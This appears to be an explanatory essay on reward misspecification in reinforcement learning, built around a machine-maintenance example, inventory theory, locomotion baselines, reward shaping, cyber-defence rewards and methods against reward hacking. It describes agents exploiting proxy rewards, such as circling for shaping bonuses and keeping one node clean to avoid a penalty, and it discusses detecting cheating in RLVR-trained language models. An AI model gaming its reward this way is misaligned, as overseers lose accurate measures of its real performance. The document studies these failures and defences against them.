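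Wang and colleagues argue that monitoring the outputs of large models is not enough, because a model can exploit a rare loophole while its overall behaviour stays close to the original. Researchers have therefore begun to look for warning signs in the internal activity of the model and of the network that scores it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, for language models that learn from an automatic checker, no detector can tell whether a model is cheating from the training record alone. The same prompts, answers and rewards can fit two different accounts of which answers are correct. A detector must give the same result in both cases, even if the model is cheating in only one of them.

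The same problem arises with the machine when its program records no cost for a breakdown. "Always run" is the right policy if the manufacturer pays for repairs under warranty, but it is a hack if the owner pays. The training records are identical in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out who pays.

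## When is it right to ignore the state?

Even an evaluator who knows who pays for repairs can't call "always run" a fault without asking how much the sensor could add. Ignoring the state is a mistake only if a policy could earn more by using it. The value of state information measures that gain. It is the best return of any policy minus the best return of a state-independent one:

value = max J(π) over all policies − max J(π) over state-independent policies.

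For the machine, the value is 8.8 − 4 = 4.8 a day, more than half of what the best policy earns. If the machine is worn on only 1% of days, "always run" earns 9.4 and following the sensor earns 9.88, so the value drops to 0.48. If a breakdown costs only 1, the value is zero. Less accurate features also lower the value, which falls from 4.8 to 3.84 with the sensor that misses 20% of worn days.

A schedule fixed in advance is also state-independent, because the agent's observations can't change it. For the machine that wears out every ten days, an evaluator who compared a policy that uses the sensor only with "always run" would credit the sensor with a gain that a fixed schedule can also provide.

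### Ordering stock without looking at the shelf

The best-studied example comes from inventory theory. Each day, a shop receives the order it placed L days ago, places a new order, and serves its customers. L is called the lead time. If the shop starts the day with stock I, receives x and faces demand D, it starts the next day with

I′ = max(0, I + x − D).

Each leftover unit costs h to hold, and each unit of unmet demand costs p because the customer buys elsewhere. Demand is drawn independently each day from a fixed distribution. The state consists of the stock on hand and all outstanding orders.

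A constant-order policy orders the same quantity r every day. This r has to be below the average demand μ, or stock would pile up without limit. In the long run the shop sells everything it receives, so it loses μ − r units of demand a day, and its average cost is

h × (average leftover stock) + p(μ − r).

The lead time does not appear in this formula. If demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 units, h is 1 and p is 4, the best constant order is about 67 units. The average cost is then 200 a day, with 67 for holding stock and 133 for lost sales.

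With a long lead time, today's stock is of little use in predicting what the shop will need when today's order arrives, because many days of random demand come in between. A stock-out in the meantime resets the stock to zero, whatever it was before. Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models*, conclude that "being smart" then brings almost no benefit. This result depends on customers leaving when the shop is out of stock. If they wait instead, the best policy at any lead time is a base-stock policy, in which the shop orders enough to bring its stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed level.

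When unmet demand is lost, a base-stock policy can do worse than a constant order, which ignores the state. The base-stock policy orders the previous day's sales each day, so random swings in demand reappear in deliveries L days later. In an unpublished 2004 manuscript, Reiman showed for a closely related model that the best base-stock policy is cheaper than the best constant order up to a critical lead time and more expensive beyond it. Reiman did not compare either with the optimal policy, which was unknown.

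Goldberg and colleagues proved that for any ε between 0 and 1, the best constant order costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum once the lead time and planning period are long enough. But the lead time their proof requires grows with 1/ε² and is impractically long.

*Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time* (Xin and Goldberg, 2014) builds on an earlier version of that result and proves a much stronger bound for long-run average cost. The proof replaces the optimal policy's varying orders with their average. Because leftover stock is a convex function of the orders, this averaging can't raise the expected leftover stock. The remaining gap is the difference between the stock after L days of constant orders, starting from an empty shop, and the long-run stock. It shrinks exponentially with L. For exponential demand, each extra day of lead time cuts the bound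 by at least 25% if a lost sale costs the same as holding a unit for a day, by about 7% if it costs 4 times as much, and by only 0.7% if it costs 39 times as much.

These are worst-case guarantees, and constant orders often do well at much shorter lead times. *Old and New Methods for Lost-Sales Inventory Systems* (Zipkin, 2008) used test problems small enough to solve exactly, though one with a lead time of four already had 228,581 states. The table gives average costs at that lead time, as reported in *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (van Jaarsveld and Arts, 2021). Average demand is 5 units, and holding a unit costs 1.

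| Demand | Cost of a lost sale | Optimal policy | Best constant order | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4 | 4.73 | 5.27 | 11% |
| Poisson | 9 | 6.84 | 10.27 | 50% |
| Poisson | 19 | 8.89 | 15.78 | 78% |
| Poisson | 39 | 10.79 | 18.21 | 69% |
| Geometric | 4 | 10.61 | 11.00 | 4% |
| Geometric | 9 | 16.58 | 18.19 | 10% |
| Geometric | 19 | 22.95 | 28.60 | 25% |
| Geometric | 39 | 29.36 | 36.73 | 25% |

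The constant order always costs less than twice the optimum, and in three of the eight cases it is within 12% of it. It does better under geometric demand, which varies more from day to day and so makes future stock harder to predict. In the geometric case with a penalty of 4, the value of state information falls from 1.18 at a lead time of one to 0.76, 0.53 and 0.39 at lead times of two, three and four. Reiman's crossover also appears in this case, where the best base-stock policy costs 10.70 at a lead time of two and 11.13 at three, while the constant order costs 11.00 at both.

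The 50% in the second row overstates the value of observing the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024) includes a "bracket" policy that follows a fixed schedule of whole-number orders, such as 4, 5, 4, 5, so that the average order can be a fraction. This policy ignores the stock, yet it lowers the cost from 10.27 to 8.03, which is 17% above the optimum. About two thirds of the apparent value of observing the stock therefore came from comparing the optimum with too narrow a set of state-independent policies.

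### Walking without sensors

Open-loop controllers, which choose their actions without any observations, have also competed with deep reinforcement learning on simulated robots. Unlike the open-loop replay used as a test, they don't copy a policy that had observations. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made each joint of a robot follow a wave,

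q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where q is the joint's target position. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. A search program tuned the speeds, along with each joint's amplitude a, shift φ and offset b. This came to about a dozen numbers per robot, while the PPO networks had about 800 times as many parameters. The table compares the average scores with those of PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that reuses past experience.

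| Simulated robot | Open-loop waves | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

(The PPO scores for Hopper and Walker have the same margin of error as well as the same value, so one is probably a copying error.)

The waves beat PPO on three of the five robots, but SAC beat the waves on four. In simulations of a four-legged robot with springy joints, SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second and the waves reached 0.55. On the real robot, the waves reached 0.36 metres per second and SAC's policy only 0.04, because SAC's jerky commands didn't suit the motors.

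Raffin and colleagues also found that an agent can use a feature it doesn't need. SAC's scores fell quickly when they added noise to one sensor. When they trained SAC with that noise from the start, it learned to ignore the sensor and still did well.

Random pushes lowered the waves' scores, and an open-loop controller can't get up after a fall or follow a changing goal. The learned policy ignored the state, but it relied on a simpler controller that used measured joint positions to turn its targets into motor forces.

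Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) explain in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* when open-loop control, which follows a fixed sequence of actions, is enough. Disturbances must be small and the system must be stable, meaning that small differences in its state don't grow. The sequences their algorithms learn can swing a pendulum upright if nothing disturbs it. Holding the pendulum upright normally requires feedback, as does following a path in noisy conditions or playing Go. On Ant and HalfCheetah, their fixed sequences scored about as well as SAC over 100 steps, even though the starting position varied.

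### When a small average gain is misleading

State information can have a small average value even when the wrong action in a rare state is very costly. When the machine is worn on 1% of days, the sensor is worth 0.48 a day because it saves 48 on each of about four days a year. If the machine is instead worn on one day in 10,000 and a breakdown costs 5,000, the sensor is worth 0.50 a day, almost the same, but the whole gain comes from one day every 27 years on average. A 1,000-day test has a 90% chance of including no worn days, in which case the sensor's measured value would be zero.

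If the return includes every cost and the owner can absorb the loss, the average return is still the right measure, and ignoring the sensor lowers it only slightly. The objection is much stronger when a single loss could kill someone or bankrupt the firm. An evaluator should therefore report the average, how often the state would change the best action, and how much the wrong action reduces the return each time. To measure this for rare states, the evaluator needs to start the simulator in them deliberately.

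Ignoring the state quickly becomes harder to justify as lost sales become more expensive. Van Jaarsveld and Arts compared constant orders with a policy that uses the state, in 216 larger problems with lead times of one to six. On average, constant orders cost 0.6% more when a lost sale cost the same as holding a unit, 15% more when it cost 9 times as much, and 110% more when it cost 99 times as much. The shop that orders 67 units a day turns away a third of its demand, which is sensible only if 4 is the full cost of a lost sale.

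Conditions can also change after training. If the share of worn days rises from 1% to 10%, following the sensor earns 1.08 less a day, while "always run" earns 5.40 less. A drop in the shop's average demand from 100 units to 60 would be worse, because a daily order of 67 would then exceed demand and stock would grow by about 7 units a day until someone intervened. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the distribution of demand stays the same.

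A policy can guard against this with very little use of the state. The capped base-stock policy orders whatever a base-stock policy would, up to a fixed maximum. It can behave like a constant order most of the time, but it cuts back when stock builds up. On Zipkin's test problems, van Jaarsveld and Arts found that it cost an average of 0.7% more than the optimum, while constant orders cost 47.4% more.

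### Estimating the value when the optimum is unknown

In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible return, but an evaluator can still set upper and lower bounds on the value of state information.

For a lower limit, find the best state-independent policy, then look for any policy that beats it by using the state. One systematic way is to assume that the shop will go back to constant orders tomorrow, and to choose today's order to minimise the expected cost from now on, given the current state. For exponential demand, van Jaarsveld and Arts prove that this leads to a simple rule, which is to order enough that the expected stock when the order arrives equals

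p(μ − r) / h.

In the example with a mean demand of 100, the target is 133 units. The constant order also leaves an average of 133 units on the shelf after a delivery, about 67 left over and 67 new. The rule therefore keeps the same average stock but corrects for forecast surpluses and shortages.

With a tuned target, the rule costs 10.64 in the geometric case with a penalty of 4 and a lead time of four. The constant order costs 11.00, so using the state can save at least 0.36, and the optimal policy saves 0.39. Moradi, Arts and Drent (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems*, prove that for most demand distributions, the best rule of this kind gets arbitrarily close to the optimum at very long lead times if lost sales are expensive enough.

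An imaginary shop that could set its stock freely every morning, with instant deliveries and free returns, would do at least as well as any real policy. With exponential demand and the costs above, it would stock 161 units and pay an average of 161 a day. The constant order costs 200 a day, so the state is worth at most 39 a day at any lead time. At a lead time of 50, Xin and Goldberg's bound is tighter and limits the value to about 15. At a lead time of 10, their bound would allow an optimum as low as 76, so the imaginary shop gives the tighter limit.

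If the upper limit is small, a state-independent policy is close to the best available, and further training can't gain much. If the lower limit is large, a policy that ignores the state performs well below the best available.

A failed search for a better policy doesn't put an upper limit on how much using the state could help. In the Poisson case with a penalty of 4 and a lead time of four, *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph* lists a cost of 5.05 for the deep reinforcement learning agent A3C, which receives the full state. The bracket policy, which ignores the state, costs 5.02. The optimum is 4.73, and another learning agent in the same comparison reached 4.76, so A3C's result doesn't show that the state is worthless. *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control* (2020) also reports a general learning method that came close to the optimum on this family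 of problems.

A result can depend on how many training configurations researchers try. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an inventory system for Alibaba's Tmall shopping platform. The researchers had to try 32 configurations before PPO beat a competing method, but only 7 when they built a base-stock rule into the policy. A team that stopped after 20 configurations of ordinary PPO would have wrongly concluded that it could not beat the competing method.

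The search for the best state-independent policy can fail too, which makes the state look more valuable than it is. On Ant, SAC beat the open-loop waves by 3,279 points. When Raffin and colleagues tripled the search budget for the waves, their score rose from 1,235 to 2,130 and the gap shrank to 2,384. The value of state information could be smaller than either gap, because a better open-loop controller may exist.

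## Do simpler rewards prevent the problem?

When good decisions depend on the state, the reward has to give the agent a reason to use it. Some of the earlier failures came from reward terms that designers had added to help training, such as the 0.01 for each successful call in the slide-making task. Strict penalties for deadlocks could also keep trains in the depot. One remedy is to drop the added terms and reward only the goal.

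A reward for the goal alone is sparse, because most steps earn nothing that distinguishes one action from another. A dense reward scores nearly every step, which can make learning easier. In job-shop scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs quickly, the total time is known only at the end. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) therefore favours rewards at each step, because they make it easier to tell which decisions helped. An agent that must bring a chemical process to an exact setting may never succeed early in training, leaving it almost nothing to learn from. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) suggests rewarding closeness to the target instead, but warns that this can bias the policy or create false optima.

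### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't change the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

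[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the last term also vanishes because γᵀ shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

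*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the condition on final states as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. If a failed episode can end in a state with a potential of 9, the agent keeps 9 discounted points, which may make failing there worthwhile.

An arbitrary bonus doesn't cancel in this way. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle on a short road. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, so a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. Going forward and back now earns 1 in total. Without discounting, a cyclist who repeats this forever collects more reward than one who reaches the goal. If the designer instead gives each place a potential 3 higher than the one before,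 a move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained, and the round trip earns −2, as it did originally.

This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Some of these rewards are still harmless. For example, a bonus of 0.01 a day for running the machine would leave "follow the sensor" as the best policy, because the gain from servicing a worn machine is far larger.

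Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. If the machine's reward omits repair costs, "always run" remains the optimal policy whichever potentials the designer chooses.

### Why an unchanged optimum may not be enough

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to solve. Theory is much more useful for the first question. For making the task easier, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent could then choose well by looking only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would have little need for the agent. In the broker task, even shaping based on an exact solution brought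 no reliable improvement.

A badly chosen potential can make learning harder. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, and γ is 0.99. At 200 steps from the goal, moving closer earns a bonus of 2.99, standing still earns 2, and moving away earns 1.01. Moving closer still earns the most, but all three bonuses are positive, so a policy-gradient method without a suitable baseline would reinforce whichever action the agent happened to try.

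The timing of a reward also matters. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained teams of agents to cross laser beams that a teammate had to block. Crossing a beam was necessary to reach the exit but earned no reward. With a potential-based bonus for the first crossing, the agents learned a good policy much faster. Delaying the bonus by one to four steps made the results progressively worse, although the number of rewarded steps stayed the same.

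Sparse rewards have their own difficulty, which depends mostly on where the agent starts. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analysed a simple model in which an agent makes a series of moves and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. Let d be the distance between the target and where the untrained agent tends to end up, measured in units of the target's effective size. When d is large, learning time is roughly proportional to

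e^(d²/2) / d².

By this formula, an agent that starts at d = 6 takes nearly 10,000 times as long as one that starts at d = 4. Delaying the reward until the end of the episode had a much smaller effect. The agent first learned to reach the target, then improved its route.

The model leaves out the random variation from training on a limited number of episodes. In practice, when many decisions share one final reward, it is hard to tell which mattered, so waiting is probably a greater disadvantage than the model implies.

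*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports grid-world experiments that fit the prediction about distance. A PPO agent had 3,000 training episodes to learn to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the sparse reward, it succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid. When a language model wrote extra rewards and revised them after short trial runs, the success rate on the 8×8 grid rose to 97.6%. This used up to 50% more training episodes, which is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

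The extra rewards were not potential-based, and some did harm. On the 5×5 grid, the language model's first attempts averaged 85.3%, worse than with no extra reward. Wang and colleagues call one recurring fault reward flooding, in which the agent can accumulate bonuses without completing the task. They point out that a bonus for every step can favour longer episodes, whereas a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate.

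A sparse reward sometimes slows learning without hurting final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to turn crystals to a target orientation. Agents given a sparse reward learned more slowly than those given a dense one but performed equally well by the end.

### Five rewards for defending a network

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared sparse and dense rewards on an operational task. They set up their first simulator, Yawning Titan, as a line of 2 to 50 computers. An attacker enters at a fixed computer and attacks on 90% of steps, and every attack succeeds. The defender can scan the network or restore a computer, and in the extended version can also place a decoy. The second simulator, MiniCAGE, has 13 computers in user, enterprise and operational subnets, and 145 possible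 actions. The attacker moves from the user computers to the operational server.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker impacts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | both of the above |
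| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | not used |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised node, plus action costs | the simulator's standard reward |

For each reward and setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Each group had a different reward, so they couldn't use reward to compare the agents. They also noticed that the simulators' rewards miss some attacks. If the attacker takes over a node and the defender restores it within the same step, the network looks clean when the program calculates the reward.

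Their ground-truth score therefore counts compromised nodes both partway through the step and at its end, and keeps the larger number:

score = max(m_intra, m_end).

If three nodes are compromised during the step and two at the end, the score is 3, and lower scores are better. The best possible average is 0.9 when the attacker moves first, because the defender cannot prevent the attack that comes on 90% of steps. It is 0 when the defender moves first and has decoys.

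The table shows average scores for PPO agents with decoys. "Optimal" is the number of training runs, out of 25, that reached the best possible score.

| Reward | All sizes and orders | 50 nodes, attacker first | Optimal | 50 nodes, defender first | Optimal | 50 nodes, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 25 | 1.36 | 23 | 26.98 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 0 | 24.33 | 0 | 33.10 |
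| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 25 | 0.81 | 24 | 18.04 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 12.53 | 0 | 8.42 | 0 | 32.39 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 10.05 | 0 | 6.71 | 0 | 31.44 |

On the 50-node network with a fixed order of moves, the two rewards for a clean network produced optimal agents in 97 of 100 runs, while the other rewards produced none. With a random order, where the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row, agents did badly on average under every reward. Averaged over all settings, DQN agents also did best with the two rewards for a clean network.

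The sparse negative reward did worst, so a simple reward can still be a poor one. An agent can avoid its penalty by keeping a single node clean. When the attacker moved first, these agents averaged a reward of 0.0, the highest possible, while an average of 9.3 nodes were compromised across the network sizes. Bates and colleagues add that a penalty for disaster becomes less informative as the agent improves, because disasters become rare.

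The reason the dense rewards did badly is less clear. When the attacker moves first, a defender who restores the entry node on every step ends each step with a clean network and receives no penalty under the dense negative reward. This policy is optimal for both that reward and the ground-truth score, but training failed to find it.

The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. On 50 nodes, the dense penalty can reach 50 per step, compared with at most 1 for the sparse rewards. Bates and colleagues found that in the PPO software they used, large errors in the value estimates can crowd out updates to the policy. They fixed this, but reported using the fix only with variants of the sparse positive reward. Dividing the dense penalty by the number of nodes would test whether sparsity or scale made the difference. The sign of the reward was not the main factor, since on ten nodes a reward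 of 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise worked about as well as +1 and 0.

These results also can't show that sparse rewards would stop an agent from ignoring a state that matters, because the best policy in these settings is to repeat one action. The attacker always enters at the same place and nearly always attacks. With the attacker moving first, agents trained on the two successful rewards chose "restore node" on all 100 steps, and with the defender moving first, sparse positive agents placed a decoy on 99.37 of the 100 steps. The sparse rewards did help PPO find a correct constant policy, which is useful.

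### A harder network and a costly action

MiniCAGE gives the defender more reason to respond to the state. The table shows averages for PPO agents, with counts per 100-step episode.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Sparse positive-negative | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score | 1.29 | 2.77 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Score in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 3.64 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
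| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 4.93 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access, operational server | 0.33 | 11.55 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access, enterprise computers | 1.31 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access, user computers | 20.64 | 1.07 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restore actions | 66.33 | 28.60 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

The detailed penalties in the standard reward steered agents towards restoring the wrong computers. That reward subtracts 1 for restoring a computer, 1 for each step an enterprise computer is compromised and 0.1 for each step a user computer is compromised. Restoring a user computer therefore directly reduces the total penalty only if the attacker would otherwise hold it for more than ten steps. But the attacker has to pass through the user computers to reach anything more valuable. Agents trained on the standard reward restored enterprise computers 57 times per episode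 and user computers 16 times. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored enterprise computers 3 times and user computers 63 times, and kept the attacker mostly among the user computers.

An agent with no penalty for an action may still use it sparingly, but only when the task itself gives it a reason to. Restoring a computer disrupts whoever is using it, and the sparse positive agents did it 22% less often than agents trained on the standard reward, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. They probably needed fewer restores because they stopped attacks earlier. However, they used another cleaning action, "remove", 15 times per episode, compared with 3 for the standard agents, so the total number of cleaning actions fell by only 8%. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the complex dense reward deducted 0.5 per restore, and its agents restored less often than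 the sparse positive ones (81 times compared with 100).

The standard reward did better on the most serious outcome, impacts on the operational server. Agents trained with it allowed 0.03 impacts per episode, compared with 0.28 for sparse positive agents. Adding an explicit penalty for impacts didn't help, since the sparse positive-negative agents allowed 2.56. Bates and colleagues suggest that the sparse agents may have explored too little, or that the standard agents protect the server by sacrificing enterprise computers.

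Which agent is preferable depends on how much harm an impact does compared with privileged access. The sparse positive agents allowed 0.25 more impacts per episode and about 12 fewer cases of privileged access. If all privileged access is equally harmful, they are better only if one impact does less harm than about 47 such cases. The ground-truth score can't be used to decide this, because it counts a compromised laptop and a compromised operational server equally. It is also closer to the sparse positive reward than to the standard one, which gives the sparse agents some advantage. Even so, they scored only slightly better on average, and their worst results were worse.

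### Which tasks begin at the goal

Bates and colleagues explain that sparse rewards work well in network defence partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. The agent therefore earns its first rewards immediately and has to learn to keep earning them. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared sparse and dense rewards when the goal state was rare. The defender moved first and had no decoys, so a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker rested, which it did 10% of the time. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward still did better than those trained with the dense negative reward on networks of two and five nodes. They did worse on larger networks, averaging 3.91 compromised nodes against 1.76 for the dense reward on ten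 nodes, and 12.68 against 8.30 on 50 nodes.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which shares several authors with these studies, recommends sparse rewards that the agent can reach. It suggests training on small networks before moving to larger ones.

Many operational tasks also consist of keeping something in good condition, such as a power grid that starts without a blackout, a new machine that starts in working order, or a shop that can start with stock on its shelves. Other tasks start far from the goal, with trains outside the network, jobs unfinished, or a patient already ill with sepsis. In these tasks, an agent rewarded only for the final outcome may have little to learn from unless it starts with a reasonable policy or practises on easier cases.

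Even when the agent starts at the goal, a simple reward also needs the agent's choices to affect it soon enough. In Yawning Titan, a defender that does nothing usually loses a node on the first step. But in the bearing simulation, even unserviced bearings last for hundreds of steps, so a reward of 1 for each step with every bearing working would at first be the same for good and bad policies.

A sparse reward can also leave out the costs that give the agent a reason to use the state. Suppose the machine's agent earns 1 for each day of production, and a worn machine breaks before producing anything. "Always run" produces on 90% of days and breaks down on the rest, while following the sensor produces on the same 90% and services the machine on the rest, so both earn the same reward. If the agent instead earns 1 for each day without a breakdown, servicing every day does as well as following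 the sensor. Both rewards are simple and sound sensible, but neither gives the agent a reason to read the sensor. For that, the designer has to include both the value of production and the cost of a breakdown.

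## Can a faulty reward be repaired, or its effects limited?

A designer who leaves the cost of a breakdown out of the reward may not notice, and may struggle to estimate that cost even after seeing what the agent does. Researchers have therefore developed methods that start from a faulty reward or no reward. These methods use a policy that people already trust, human judgements of the agent's behaviour, a written description of the goal, or a separate measure of success.

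### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under that policy. Hacking occurs when an agent optimizes such a proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Suppose the machine's reference policy follows the sensor, and the proxy omits the repair bill. Under this policy, the machine is either healthy and run, which earns 10 under both rewards, or worn and serviced, which earns −2 under both, so the correlation is 1. An agent that maximizes the proxy always runs the machine and earns a true reward of 4 a day instead of 8.8, which is hacking by this definition. But if the reference policy is "always run", the same agent does no worse than the reference, so its behavior does not count as hacking.

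The definition leads to a guarantee. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average proxy and true reward per step (with later steps discounted), π₀ the reference policy, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. For any policy π that uses only state-action pairs that occur under π₀,

[J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)] / σ₂ ≥ (1/r) × {[J₁(π) − J₁(π₀)] / σ₁ − √((1 − r²)χ²)}.

The term χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. If μ(s, a) and μ₀(s, a) are the shares of time that π and π₀ spend taking action a in state s, then

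χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

The χ² divergence is zero when the agent and the reference policy devote identical shares of their time to each state-action pair, and it grows quickly when the agent often does something that the reference policy rarely does. A gain on the proxy guarantees a true gain only if it exceeds the penalty term. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximize J₁(π) − λ√χ², and they derive a suggested value of λ = σ₁√(1 − r²).

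If the reference is the perfect sensor-following policy, r is 1 and the penalty disappears. The guarantee then depends only on its condition, which rules out running a worn machine because the reference policy never runs one.

Suppose instead that the maintenance crew misses the wear on a tenth of the mornings when the machine is worn, and runs it anyway. The crew's policy earns 8.32 a day, and the correlation drops to 0.71. Switching to "always run" would raise the proxy by 0.18 a day but incur a penalty of about 2.4, so the agent stays with the crew's policy. The penalty prevents the hack but doesn't correct the crew's mistakes. Servicing the machine every time it is worn would earn 8.8 a day, but the proxy counts the extra services only as a cost.

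### Why the penalty covers states

Developers of language models commonly penalize changes in a model's action probabilities. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, this is equivalent to penalizing changes in the states and actions that occur. The two penalties are also equivalent for the original machine, whose condition each morning doesn't depend on earlier actions. But when actions have lasting effects, a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states, as with the slightly lower insulin doses described earlier.

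Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on how far a policy's action probabilities differ from the reference policy's, there is some task where a policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalized proxy but worse on the true reward. In one part of the task they use to prove this, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from a good state to a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance is 1%. Doubling it to 2% barely changes the action probabilities, but it raises the discounted share of time spent in the bad state from about a half to about two thirds.

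In a large task, the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair is hard to calculate directly. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) instead trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. ORPO then subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the agent's behaviour looks unlike the reference policy's, updates the agent with PPO, and repeats. The table gives median true returns over five runs in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, where training on the proxy alone did far worse than the reference policy.

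| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

The penalty on states and actions closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic task. (These figures use χ². The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes rare behaviour less severely, gave slightly worse results.)

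The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which an operator couldn't identify without measuring the true reward. The suggested value of λ also requires that measurement, because it depends on r. However, the penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions alone.

A poor reference policy limits what the method can achieve. If a better policy requires an action that the reference never takes in that state, the guarantee doesn't cover it. In their paper on reward repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the poor policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy again. This problem is worst when the reference ignores the state. If the crew always runs the machine, a strict penalty prevents the agent from ever servicing it, even if the reward now includes the repair bill.

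### Correcting the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the reward itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's proxy and adds a correction g, which a neural network calculates from the state, the action and the next state. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy.
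3. Ask which episode is better in each pair, with one episode from each policy.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far, and start again.

Over 100 mornings, on ten of which the machine is worn, "always run" scores 900 on the proxy that omits repairs, and following the sensor scores 880. The real earnings are 400 and 880, so a manager who sees both records should prefer following the sensor. A correction that lowers the reward for running a worn machine by more than 2 is enough to make servicing the better choice, even if it doesn't reflect the full cost of a breakdown.

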